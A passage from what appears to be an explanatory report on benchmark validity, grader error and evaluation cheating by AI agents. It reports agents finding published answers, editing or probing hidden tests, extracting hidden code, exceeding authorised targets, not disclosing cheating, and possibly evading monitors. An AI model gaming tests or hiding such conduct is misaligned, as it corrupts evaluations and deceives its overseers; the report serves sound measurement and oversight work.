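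Successful cheating was rare on most of the benchmarks. Agents cheated in 0.3% of logs on Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, by finding published solutions online. On SWE-bench Verified, 0.1% of logs contained a fix taken from a later version of the software, and 0.2% contained code that passed the tests without solving the problem. The rate was 4.8% on CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, because agents knocked the target server offline by general means instead of exploiting the specified weakness. That version had only 15 tasks, and several models found the same loopholes in a few of them.

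People confirmed each successful case, but the search tool may have missed others, so CAISI presents the rates as lower bounds. Failed attempts were much more common. All 14 models in one comparison tried at least once to guess the secret answer to a Cybench puzzle, and none succeeded. Some agents edited the tests on SWE-bench Verified, but this didn't raise their scores because the benchmark restores the original tests before grading. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not apply to current agents.

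Under CAISI's definition, an agent can cheat without breaking any rule it was given. When CAISI collected these logs, its CVE-Bench instructions did not require agents to use the specified weakness, so the 4.8% is a good measure of invalid passes but a poor measure of disobedience. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) instead defines cheating as taking an out-of-scope action. Every model it tested for this behaviour attempted to cheat, but that result and CAISI's percentages measure different things.

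Invalid passes also make comparisons between agents unfair. NIST notes that a loophole effectively penalises models that stay closer to the intended task. It also describes an experiment in which researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic made impossible versions of common benchmarks, so any pass had to come from a shortcut. Some leading models cheated in most cases.

### Tests that reject correct work

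OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, published in February 2026, concerns mainly the opposite error. The company reviewed 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, choosing those that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one. At least 59.4% had flawed tests that could reject a correct fix, for instance by requiring details that the task description never mentioned. (The BenchJack paper cites this audit as evidence that incorrect solutions could pass, which reverses the finding.)

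The 59.4% flaw rate applies only to the problems OpenAI reviewed, which were chosen because a strong model struggled with them. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark, though the 362 that OpenAI did not review may contain more flawed ones. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. This makes the flaw worse, because a model that has memorized the original fix can supply a detail that a model that has not seen the problem has no way to guess.

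METR's study of maintainers found that the tests had wrongly rejected a patch on only one of the 27 problems it checked. This is compatible with OpenAI's finding because OpenAI looked for tests that could reject some correct fix, while METR looked at patches that agents had actually submitted. Most of those patches were wrong, and even a fair test would have rejected them.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. The Decoder reports that some are too strict, too vague or misleading because they come from real software projects. The forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a separate audit of the full set, puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15–24%, including some whose tests require an exact class name. The lower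 estimate may reflect a narrower definition of a broken task. Both audits support treating small differences between high scores with caution.

### When a flaw changes a published result

To show that a flaw changed a published result, an auditor needs to connect the flaw to the runs behind that result. The developers of IQuest-Coder-V1 reported a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench, but Wang and colleagues recount that the model had copied roughly a quarter of its correct answers from the projects' version histories. Without those answers the score would be about 61%, although the model might have solved some of those problems without copying.

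Even a flaw that affects few tasks can change a ranking when scores are close. Zhu and colleagues cite research which found that incorrect patches passed the tests on 5.2% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, making 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions wrong.

Zhu and colleagues found that an agent could score 100% on SWE-Lancer, a coding benchmark, by overwriting the tests. This flaw makes any SWE-Lancer score less trustworthy until someone has checked the runs, but it does not show that any published score is false. Assuming that agents have exploited every vulnerable benchmark would discard legitimate results, while waiting for proof of exploitation would leave readers relying on scores that nobody can verify.

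### The case for reading the logs, and its costs

A pass rate alone doesn't show which of these situations applies. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* notes that models with similar pass rates may differ in how often they take disruptive actions or misreport their progress. Logs can also reveal software faults that made a task unsolvable. When users of SWE-bench Verified discovered that agents could see later fixes in a project's history, they could check how much this had affected the leaderboard because the logs were in the benchmark's public repository.

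Reading a small sample is not enough to rule out rare cheating. If 0.3% of runs contain a successful cheat, as in the Cybench logs, a random sample of 100 misses all of them about 74% of the time:

$$(1-0.003)^{100} \approx 0.74.$$

An auditor would have to read about 1,000 logs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. One log from a long task can take hours to read, so CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends having language models search the logs before people check what they find.

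CAISI began with model reviewers that flagged too much, such as any use of the internet, and refined their instructions after people examined the flagged runs. Using several models reduced the effect of any one reviewer's mistakes, and their disagreements helped to identify unclear rules. Giving the reviewers the intended solutions made them much more reliable, but publishing those solutions to help other auditors risks putting them into the training data of future models. Sharing logs also helps other auditors, and CAISI suggests that evaluators who want to protect an unpublished test set share the logs for a representative subset of tasks. Evaluators who can't share any logs, for instance because of trade secrets, can still describe how they ran the tests and checked the logs for cheating.

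If rule-breaking is common, evaluators can fail any run the reviewer flags, but they then need to count the honest runs it fails by mistake. HackDetect's judge wrongly flagged 2 of 12 genuine derivations. That error rate may be tolerable when a person checks each case, but not when the verdict automatically decides the score. A developer who then uses that score as a reward would also be training agents to get past the reviewer.

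Closing a loophole can change what a benchmark measures. Blocking the internet stops an agent from looking up answers, but it also keeps the agent from installing software or reading documentation the way a human programmer would. CAISI now runs its coding tests offline, while its security tests allow agents to install software and visit a few approved sites. It also rewrote its instructions to state which shortcuts the evaluators would not accept. This change also reduced false alarms from the model reviewers.

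Agents may not admit to cheating in their logs. AISI reports that models did not reliably disclose it when asked and often did not mention it in their recorded reasoning. Reviewers therefore need the commands an agent ran and the files it changed as well as its explanations. They also need to repeat the review when the agents change. CAISI tested models on the same Cybench puzzles, and only o3 and GPT-5, two of the more recent and capable models, succeeded by finding solutions online.

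## How to test whether a reward tracks the evaluator's standard

A grader can measure the wrong quality even if an audit finds that its code works and no agent cheated. To test for this, a benchmark builder can state what the score should show, write down the standard of good behaviour, and choose a sample of runs for people to rate blind. The builder then compares these ratings with the reward, and repeats the comparison after further optimisation.

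### The claim and the standard

The evidence needed depends on the claim being made. If the claim is that higher-scoring agents follow company policy more often, an error that affects every agent equally does not undermine it. If the claim is that a passing run is acceptable, the builder needs to know how many passing runs people would reject. The claim that developers can safely train on the reward is the hardest to support, because it covers behaviour that agents have not yet shown.

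The written standard then has to define good behaviour. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), the review of 445 language-model benchmarks mentioned earlier, recommends a precise definition that lists what it leaves out and separates its components. For a disputed concept, it also suggests stating what does not count, for example that repeating a memorised answer is not reasoning. An orchard standard might define a patch as stripped when its last apple is gone, and specify that driving rivals away with the beam does not count as stewardship.

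The builder should finish the standard before anyone sees the scores, so that nobody can change it to suit a favoured agent. Practice ratings help find unclear wording, but the runs used for practice should not count in the final comparison. In an open-ended environment, raters also need a "not covered" verdict, in addition to pass and fail, for behaviour the standard does not address. Without it, the builder won't learn how often agents do something nobody planned for.

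### Kinds of validity evidence

Construct validity comes from psychological testing, where researchers wanted to measure qualities they could not observe directly, such as personality. Im cites two classic papers on it, by Cronbach and Meehl (1955) and Messick (1995). The table shows how the kinds of evidence listed by Bean and colleagues apply to a benchmark for customer-service agents.

| Kind of validity | What it concerns | A check for the benchmark |
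| --- | --- | --- |
| Face | Whether the test looks right | Experienced staff read a sample of tasks |
| Content | Whether the tasks cover the whole construct | Compare the tasks with the company's request types and policy rules, including refusals |
| Ecological | Whether the test resembles real use | Compare simulated customers with real conversations |
| Predictive | Whether scores forecast later performance | Record scores before launch, then count complaints and reversed changes |
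| Criterion | Whether scores match a trusted measure | Compare passes with expert reviews of the full record |
| Convergent | Whether scores agree with other measures of the same construct | Correlate the reward with blind ratings of policy compliance |
| Discriminant | Whether scores stay distinct from measures of other constructs | Correlate the reward with politeness and message length |

Convergent evidence is easy to get because a more capable model tends to do better at almost everything. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) therefore calls for discriminant evidence as well. If, across agents, a reward has a correlation of 0.6 with ratings of policy compliance and 0.8 with ratings of politeness, it is a better measure of politeness, even though 0.6 looks encouraging on its own. Comparing runs by the same agent helps because it removes differences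 in general ability between agents.

Skills that a benchmark isn't meant to measure can also distort its scores. Bean and colleagues found that about a fifth of the benchmarks they reviewed required answers in a structured format, so an agent can handle the request correctly and still fail for breaking the format. They recommend testing the format skill separately and allowing retries. Only 35.2% of the reviewed articles checked their benchmark against others on similar phenomena, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

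### Choosing the runs

A random sample shows how well the reward tracks the evaluator's standard on typical runs, but it can miss the runs with the highest rewards. Those runs matter most because developers who select agents by reward keep the top scorers. A random sample of 100 from 10,000 runs contains, on average, one run from the top 1%, so the builder should rate extra runs with very high rewards.

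Late generations need extra ratings too. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that a test set shows only that a learned reward is accurate on the kind of data it contains, and optimising the reward changes the data. The same problem arises within one generation if all the sampled runs are alike. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, got more varied runs by partially training agents on several rewards.

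Rare, severe harms are the easiest to miss. In Im's study, agents made forbidden changes in 19.3% of airline episodes but only 0.8% of retail ones when no safeguard checked their changes. A random sample of 100 airline episodes would almost certainly include some, but a random sample of 100 retail episodes would include none about 45% of the time.

A cheap filter can find likely cases, such as every run in which a patch died or a database changed unexpectedly. The builder must then correct for having chosen them deliberately. Suppose a filter flags 20 of 1,000 runs, and people rate all 20 plus a random 80 of the other 980. They fail 15 of the flagged runs and 8 of the others. The raw failure rate is 23%, but each of the 80 runs stands for 12.25 runs, so the estimated rate for all 1,000 is

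$$\frac{15 + 12.25 \times 8}{1{,}000} = 11.3\%.$$

The random part is still necessary, because the filter can find only the harms that somebody thought to look for.

### Collecting blind ratings

Raters should not know the reward, the agent's name, its generation or one another's verdicts. Mixing runs from different generations in random order keeps raters from becoming stricter or more lenient as the agents change. At least two people should rate each run, because human judgments also vary. Bean and colleagues had specialists use a written guide to classify benchmark papers. On the 46 papers that two people reviewed, chance-corrected agreement averaged only 0.52.

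Raters also need evidence of what happened, because the agent's own account may be wrong. Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, ran an agent that repeatedly changed a product and measured the effect with simulated users whom the agent could not reach. The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 rounds, but the measured result stayed the same or got worse in 56% of them. A strong model judge read the full product text, the changes and its own past verdicts. The result had worsened in 44% of the rounds it accepted, and it rejected 38% of the real improvements.

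The same judge made no such false acceptances on a second task, where the product itself showed whether the agent had succeeded. The pilot was small and used simulated users, but the contrast suggests that missing evidence caused the errors, rather than a weakness in the judge. Human raters who see only the transcript would lack the same evidence, so they should also see the final database, the working program or the state of the orchard.

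### One hundred trajectories

Suppose the builder has blind verdicts on 100 randomly chosen trajectories. The evaluator's verdict here is the one that the raters agreed on.

| | Evaluator passes | Evaluator fails | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward passes | 50 | 25 | 75 |
| Reward fails | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| Total | 55 | 45 | 100 |

The reward and the evaluator agree on $50 + 20 = 70$ runs, or 70%. Much of that agreement would occur by chance. If the reward passed 75% of runs at random and the evaluator independently passed 55%, both would pass 41.25% and both would fail 11.25%, so they would agree on 52.5%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the reward actually fills:

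$$\kappa = \frac{0.70 - 0.525}{1 - 0.525} \approx 0.37.$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance.

Agreement also hides the direction of the errors. There are 25 false passes and only 5 false fails, a split far too lopsided to be luck. Three other figures separate the two kinds of error:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{50}{55} \approx 91\%, \qquad \text{specificity} = \frac{20}{45} \approx 44\%, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{50}{75} \approx 67\%.$$

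Sensitivity is another name for recall. Specificity is the share of runs failed by the evaluator that the reward also fails. This reward passes most of the good runs, but it also passes more than half of the bad ones.

The sample leaves these figures uncertain. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 31% to 59% for specificity and from about 55% to 76% for precision.

Raw agreement also changes with the mix of runs. Suppose the reward keeps the same sensitivity and specificity, but the agents improve until the evaluator passes 90% of their runs. Agreement rises to 86%, although the reward is no better at telling good runs from bad, and kappa falls to 0.32. If the evaluator passes only 10% of runs, agreement is 49% and precision is 15%. Publishing the four counts lets readers calculate whichever figure they need.

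The builder should then ask other people to regrade the 30 runs on which the reward and the evaluator disagree, along with some of the 70 on which they agree. Regrading only the disagreements can raise agreement but never lower it. If the new raters reverse the evaluator's verdict on 6 of the 30, agreement rises to 76%. If the reward and the evaluator were also both wrong about 5 of the other 70, agreement would be 71%.

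### Repeating the test after optimisation

A reward that agrees with the evaluator on today's agents may not agree on later ones, as the five orchard policies showed. Suppose the builder repeats the test after 20 more generations. The reward now passes 95 of 100 new runs, and the evaluator passes 45, all of which the reward also passes. Sensitivity has reached 100%, but agreement has fallen to 50%, precision to 47% and kappa to 0.08. A report that gave only the reward's pass rate would show an improvement from 75% to 95%, while the evaluator's pass rate has dropped from 55% to 45%.

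The drop might mean only that the raters have become stricter. Researchers can check for this by including some runs from the first round without telling the raters which they are. An agent that gains a new tool also needs a fresh round of ratings.

If developers use the ratings to choose between agents, the ratings become part of the reward and stop being an independent check. The builder can reserve a second set of tasks and raters for a final test that plays no part in selection.

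### Comparing the reward functions themselves

Ratings cover only behaviour that some agent has already shown. If the builder can write both the reward and the standard as functions, they can compare the two directly. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of what watching a trained agent can miss. An agent can reach A, B or C, and the user likes A best and C least. A faulty reward puts A first but ranks C above B. The agent goes to A and seems well behaved. If A later becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the user's last choice. Watching the agent can also make a good reward look bad if training failed.

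Their method, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), first removes differences that do not affect which policy is best. A designer might give an orchard agent a bonus for approaching an apple and deduct it again when the agent moves away. Such bonuses, known as potential shaping, can speed up learning, but the gains and losses cancel over a run. EPIC removes them by replacing each reward $R$ with

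$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big].$$

Here the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and arrives in state $s'$, $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards, and the capital letters stand for states and actions drawn at random. EPIC then finds the correlation $\rho$ between the two adjusted rewards over a sample of transitions and converts it into a distance:

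$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}.$$

Equivalent rewards have a distance of 0 and opposite ones a distance of 1. A correlation of 0.8 gives 0.32.

Gleave and colleagues prove that a small EPIC distance between two rewards limits how much the user loses when an agent follows the best policy for the other reward. The limit holds only if the sample includes every transition that would occur under the best policy for either reward. If none of the sampled states or transitions involves a stripped patch, for example, EPIC will show no difference between a reward for food and the evaluator's score. The limit is also loose. For a reward that is always +1 or −1, it is useful only when the correlation is above about 0.97, even with an ideal sample.

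EPIC combines states at random, so it also evaluates the rewards on transitions that could never happen. Gleave and colleagues defend this by arguing that those transitions may be possible in another environment. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that a learned reward may give inaccurate values for transitions unlike those in its training data.

STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) takes account of how the environment responds to actions, which it can estimate from samples. It removes every difference that leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, scales both rewards to a standard size and measures the distance $d$ between them. If the reward rates $\pi_2$ at least as highly as $\pi_1$, then the loss from switching to $\pi_2$, by the evaluator's standard $J_E$, has an upper limit:

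$$J_E(\pi_1) - J_E(\pi_2) \le U\,\big(\max_\pi J_E(\pi) - \min_\pi J_E(\pi)\big)\,d.$$

The constant $U$ is the same for any two rewards the builder compares. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues also prove a lower limit, so a large distance means that some switch of policy the reward allows would do proportionate damage. STARC measures how badly two rewards can conflict, whereas the earlier theorem on hackable rewards shows only whether they can.

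In a test on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random worlds, distances from one version of STARC had a correlation of 0.86 with the actual loss, compared with 0.78 for EPIC. The estimates were less reliable in a simulation with continuous movement. The estimated STARC distance between a reward and a shaped copy of it was 0.90, although the true distance is zero, and the estimated distance between the reward and its exact opposite was 1.71. The estimates ranked the alternative rewards sensibly, but a single estimate would have been hard to interpret.

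Both methods need the evaluator's standard as a function, which is the main obstacle for agent benchmarks because usually nobody can write one. The methods are more useful in small test worlds with a known standard, or for checking how much a revised reward differs from the old one.

### Comparing a reward with a human ranking

The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient from Muslimani and colleagues needs only one reward function and a human ranking of some runs. It asks how often the reward puts two runs in the same order as the person did. If $P$ pairs are in the same order, $Q$ are in the opposite order, $X_0$ are tied only under the reward and $Y_0$ are tied only in the human ranking, then

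$$\sigma = \frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}.$$

The coefficient runs from −1 for a reversed ranking to 1 for an identical one. In the driving example, a reward gives 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A driver who crashes on 10% of trips averages 4, so the reward ranks this driver above a parked car. A person would probably prefer the parked car. These four options form six pairs, and the reward orders the other five correctly. The coefficient is the number of correct pairs minus the number of incorrect ones, divided by the total, or $(5-1)/6 \approx 0.67$. A crash penalty of more than 90 would correct the order.

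The coefficient counts every pair equally, however serious the mistake. A reward whose only mistake was ranking the parked car above the safe trip would also get 0.67, but it would produce a useless car, while the first reward could produce a dangerous car. The builder therefore needs to look at which pairs are reversed as well as the coefficient.

The same formula works for pass-or-fail verdicts. In the first table of 100 trajectories, $50 \times 20 = 1{,}000$ pairs have the same order under the reward and the evaluator, and $25 \times 5 = 125$ have opposite orders. Another 1,350 pairs are tied only under the reward and 750 only under the evaluator, so the coefficient is 0.41. The trajectories should all be attempts at the same task, because potential shaping can change the coefficient when they start from different situations.

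Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 reinforcement learning practitioners to choose between pairs of rewards for a version of the food-and-water grid. Participants picked the reward that produced the better agent 65% of the time when they saw only the rewards, and 93% of the time when they also saw the coefficients. But the "expert" ranking used to compute the coefficients came from the grid's own performance measure. The study therefore shows that the coefficient helps when the ranking is right, but a real expert's ranking could be mistaken.

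The evidence on how many comparisons the method needs is mixed. On the grid, coefficients from 12 runs closely tracked those from 1,200. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) found that the coefficient reliably predicted which rewards would succeed in a racing game only once the set of human preferences was large enough. Its main experiments collected at most 40 preferences, whereas a full ranking of 12 runs supplies 66. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) uses a version in which people compare two single runs at a time instead of ranking a whole set.

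### Learning a rubric from benchmark outcomes

Human ratings are expensive, so a builder may want a model judge that has learned to apply the standard. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) presents RubricForge, which learns the judge's written instructions, or rubric, from past runs. It starts with a general rubric and has the judge grade runs whose benchmark outcomes are known. A language model then reads the runs the judge got wrong, along with their outcomes, and rewrites the rubric. The system keeps the rubric whose grades agree best with the benchmark on a separate set of runs, then freezes it. The judge never changes, and it grades new runs without seeing their outcomes.

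On 62 test runs from tau-bench, the learned rubric agreed with the benchmark on 77.4%, compared with 72.6% for the general one. Only 10 of the runs were successes, so a judge that marked every run as a failure would have agreed on 83.9%. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.09 for the learned rubric and 0.03 for the general one, and would be 0 for a judge that marked every run as a failure. The system also selects rubrics by raw agreement, which can favor a rubric that marks every run as a failure. Such a rubric would have agreed with the benchmark on 22 of the 26 runs used for selection, while the winning rubric agreed on 20.

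The learned rubric reduced false passes from 9 to 6 of the 52 failed runs. This is a third fewer, though Quinn and colleagues describe it as roughly half as many. The two rubrics gave different verdicts on only three runs, and the learned one was right each time. In one, the booking tool had returned a payment error, but the agent told the customer that the booking had succeeded. Three differences in the same direction could easily be chance, and both rubrics passed only 2 of the 10 successful runs.

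On WebShop, a shopping benchmark with graded scores, the learned rubric ranked runs slightly better than the general one, with rank correlations of 0.41 and 0.37. But its scores differed from the benchmark's by an average of 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.29 for the general rubric. A judge can therefore get better at comparing agents while getting worse at scoring any one of them.

All of these figures treat the benchmark's outcomes as correct. If the outcomes are faulty, RubricForge will favor judges that reproduce the faults. Suppose it learned from the reward in the first table of 100 trajectories. A judge that copied the reward would have 100% agreement and no false passes by the benchmark's count, but it would pass 25 runs that are bad by the evaluator's standard. A judge that applied the evaluator's standard perfectly would agree with the reward on only 70 runs, so RubricForge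 would choose the copy. The perfect judge's passes on the 5 good runs that the reward missed would also count as false passes on the benchmark.

A rubric revised to match a benchmark's rewards could come to reward inaction on tau-bench, where an agent that does nothing passes the airline tasks that should end without a change. If the judge fails such a run for lack of effort, the system treats the verdict as a mistake and requests a rubric that would pass it. Quinn and colleagues did not test how errors in the outcomes affect the rubric. Because the rubric is ordinary text, a person may notice a criterion that rewards inaction, but a missing criterion is harder to spot.

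A safer way to build the judge would be to train it on blind human ratings and choose rubrics by a measure that counts both false positives and false negatives. The builder would then freeze the judge and test it on rated runs that weren't used to build it, including runs from agents trained against it.

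## How to interpret a score when evaluator and reward disagree

Blind ratings can show how often a reward and an evaluator disagree, but readers of a benchmark still have to decide which claims its score supports. An orchard agent that collects false credits from the buggy tile may still be good at finding apples, so its use of the tile is better evidence against its honesty than against its skill. People use scores to support at least four kinds of claim, and a different kind of disagreement can undermine each one.

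| Claim | Disagreement that damages it most | Evidence that would help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent can do the task | Passes earned without doing the task, or honest work that the grader rejects | Honest runs on repaired tasks |
| The agent tends to behave well | Violations that the reward ignores, even rare ones | Violation counts in conditions like those of real use |
| The agent is useful in practice | Passing work that people must repair or redo | Users' verdicts and the time they spend on corrections |
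| One agent is better than another | Errors that favour one of the agents | Separate error rates for each agent |

### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's newest model, and got a capability score that depended mostly on how METR treated the model's cheating. The score was a 50% time horizon, which METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. It doesn't measure how long the model works, since agents usually finish much faster than people do.

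METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. Skilled people do most of the tasks against the clock, and the agent attempts each task six times. METR then fits a logistic curve to the agent's successes and failures. If $h$ is the horizon and $\beta$ the steepness of the curve, the probability of success on a task that takes a person time $t$ is

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}},$$

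which equals one half when $t = h$.

METR defines cheating as improving the result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task, it hid exploits in its interim submissions to learn about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon under three scoring rules.

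| Runs with detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Dropped from the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

Suppose a model attempts one long task ten times. It solves the task without cheating in three runs, fails without cheating in two and passes by cheating in five. Its pass rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if the cheating runs are excluded and 80% if cheating counts as success.

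The 30% is how often an attempt produces a legitimate solution, which is the figure a user needs if they would reject a dishonest result. The 80% is how often the model gets a passing grade by any means. It could interest someone studying how well models defeat tests, but it is a poor measure of whether the software works. The 60% is the success rate among runs where the model doesn't cheat. It is a fair estimate of honest ability only if cheating is unrelated to how hard a run is for the model. If the model cheats mainly when it is stuck, the remaining runs are the easier ones and 60% is too high.

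If the evaluator closed the shortcut, the five cheating runs would become honest attempts. The model might solve none or all of them, so its honest pass rate could be anywhere from 30% to 80%, assuming the other runs stayed the same. By the same reasoning, Sol's honest horizon could be anywhere between the two estimates of 11.3 hours and more than 270 hours, even before allowing for sampling error. Any cheating that METR's reviewers missed would also make the lower estimate too high.

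METR did not consider any of the three results robust. They depended heavily on which runs the reviewers classed as cheating, and METR believes that prompts and task wording can also affect how often a model cheats. Dropping the cheating runs left no data for several informative long tasks. The highest estimate is also far beyond 16 hours, the point at which METR considers its suite unreliable. Only five of the 228 tasks are that long, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

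A horizon beyond the longest tasks is an extrapolation, and small changes in the data can change it greatly. With a hypothetical steepness of $\beta = 1$, an agent that passes 59% of eight-hour tasks has a horizon of about 11.5 hours, while one that passes 97% has a horizon of about 259 hours.

Strong models are hard to measure even when cheating isn't the main problem. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks, which made it difficult to set an upper limit. Sol's interval of 5 to 40 hours covers only chance variation under METR's usual rule. It does not include the effect of changing the rule, and another rule gave more than 270 hours.

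METR therefore judged Sol's ability from other benchmark scores reported by OpenAI and from the long-term trend, and concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks. That is plausible, but it rests partly on the developer's own figures. Repairing the tasks and rerunning the model would give a better estimate of what it can do without cheating, though the repaired tasks would no longer show how often it cheats when it can.

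METR has since updated its tests and published the new results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Longer tasks reduce the need to extrapolate, but evaluators still have to decide how to score a run in which the model cheats.

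### From test tasks to useful work

Even an accurate horizon would not show that an agent is useful. METR's older tasks are self-contained and have success criteria that a program can check, while ordinary work often depends on context and other people. METR also warns that its human completion times come from people new to each project. An employee who already knows the project may finish the same work much faster.

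The November tests show how much the type of work matters. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, Newsroom America reports. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often agents succeeded on real research tasks at the company. In October 2026, the rate was 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% for those that would take four to eight. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running finished models, so the overall average would be a poor guide for a team that does mostly one kind of work.

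In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data like these to argue that benchmarks greatly overstate what agents can do. He estimates that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's horizons are 33 and 41 times longer.

These gaps are large, but the figures don't measure the same thing. The longer estimates are inferred from a general capability index, and Naam adjusted OpenAI's data for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Researchers inside a company may also need less time for a task than METR's contractors, so the same task would count as shorter. His comparison is therefore a stronger objection to claims about usefulness than to claims about ability on well-defined tasks. The same is true of the code that maintainers would not merge even though it passed its tests.

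### Rates of bad behaviour

Sol's cheating rate in METR's tests doesn't measure how often it misbehaves in ordinary use. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* describes how OpenAI also had Sol respond to real coding tasks from its own employees. In about 0.25% of them, Sol did something that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. At that rate, someone who gave the model ten such tasks a day for 250 days would expect about six incidents.

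The rate was much higher in a test with a difficult or impossible task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases, while Astra never did. The 0.25% and 48% rates can both be right because they describe different situations. A report of a zero rate should also include the number of runs, since a small sample can miss rare violations.

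Fewer detected violations can mean better behaviour or worse detection. Suppose a monitor flags 10% of an old agent's runs and 2% of a new one's, with no false alarms. The new agent may break the rules a fifth as often, or both agents may break them in 12.5% of runs, with the monitor catching 80% of the old agent's violations but only 16% of the new one's. METR says it could become more worried about future models if they showed far fewer faults, because the models might have learned to evade detection.

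In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a model judge for customer transactions recognised only about a fifth of the types of failure under study. The paper argues that a near-zero failure rate from such a judge is almost no evidence of the true rate unless people check some of the conversations.

### Correcting a pass rate for grading error

If a builder has measured a grader's errors, they can correct a pass rate for them. Let $\theta$ be the true share of good runs, $q_1$ the grader's sensitivity and $q_0$ its specificity. The grader passes a share $q_1$ of the good runs and $1-q_0$ of the bad ones, so the observed pass rate is

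$$p = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta).$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_1 + q_0 - 1}.$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, from a 1978 paper. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends using it for model judges and estimating their error rates from a separate set of human-labelled cases.

In the earlier example of 100 trajectories, the reward had a sensitivity of 0.91 and a specificity of 0.44. If it passes 85% of a new batch, the corrected rate is $0.29/0.35$, or about 83%. The correction is small because the false passes and false fails nearly cancel out. If optimisation has reduced the specificity to 0.20, the corrected rate is $0.05/0.11$, or about 45%, even though the published score would still be 85%.

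The formula mainly assumes that the grader makes errors at the same rates on the new runs as on the labelled ones. Training an agent on the grader may break this assumption. In the retest after 20 more generations, the grader passed 95% of runs. With the original error rates, the formula would put the true rate at an impossible 111%, although the raters passed only 45%. Apart from sampling noise, a grader with those error rates should pass between 56% and 91% of runs, so a score of 95% suggests that the rates have changed. A score within that range, such as 85%, would not reveal a change.

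The formula also assumes that the human labels are correct. The grader must be better than chance, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes, because otherwise the denominator is zero or negative. To derive the estimator's uncertainty, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also assumes that the labelled sample and the new runs are independent.

A weak grader can make the corrected rate very imprecise. A pass rate of 85% from 500 runs has a margin of about ±3 points. The correction divides that margin by its denominator, so a denominator of 0.35 widens it to 9 points and one of 0.11 widens it to 28. These margins don't include the uncertainty in the grader's error rates. In the first sample, the interval for specificity ran from 31% to 59%, which would put the corrected rate anywhere from 73% to 88%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge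 Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the denominator is small.

The correction works better with an accurate grader. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of comments from different reviewers of scientific papers were similar. Its sensitivity was 87.1% and its specificity 96.8%, so the denominator (sensitivity + specificity − 1) was 0.84. To calculate an interval, the researchers redrew the sample of papers and both error rates 10,000 times, correcting the result each time. The interval therefore covers chance variation in both the labels and the papers, but the researchers still list constant error rates as an assumption.

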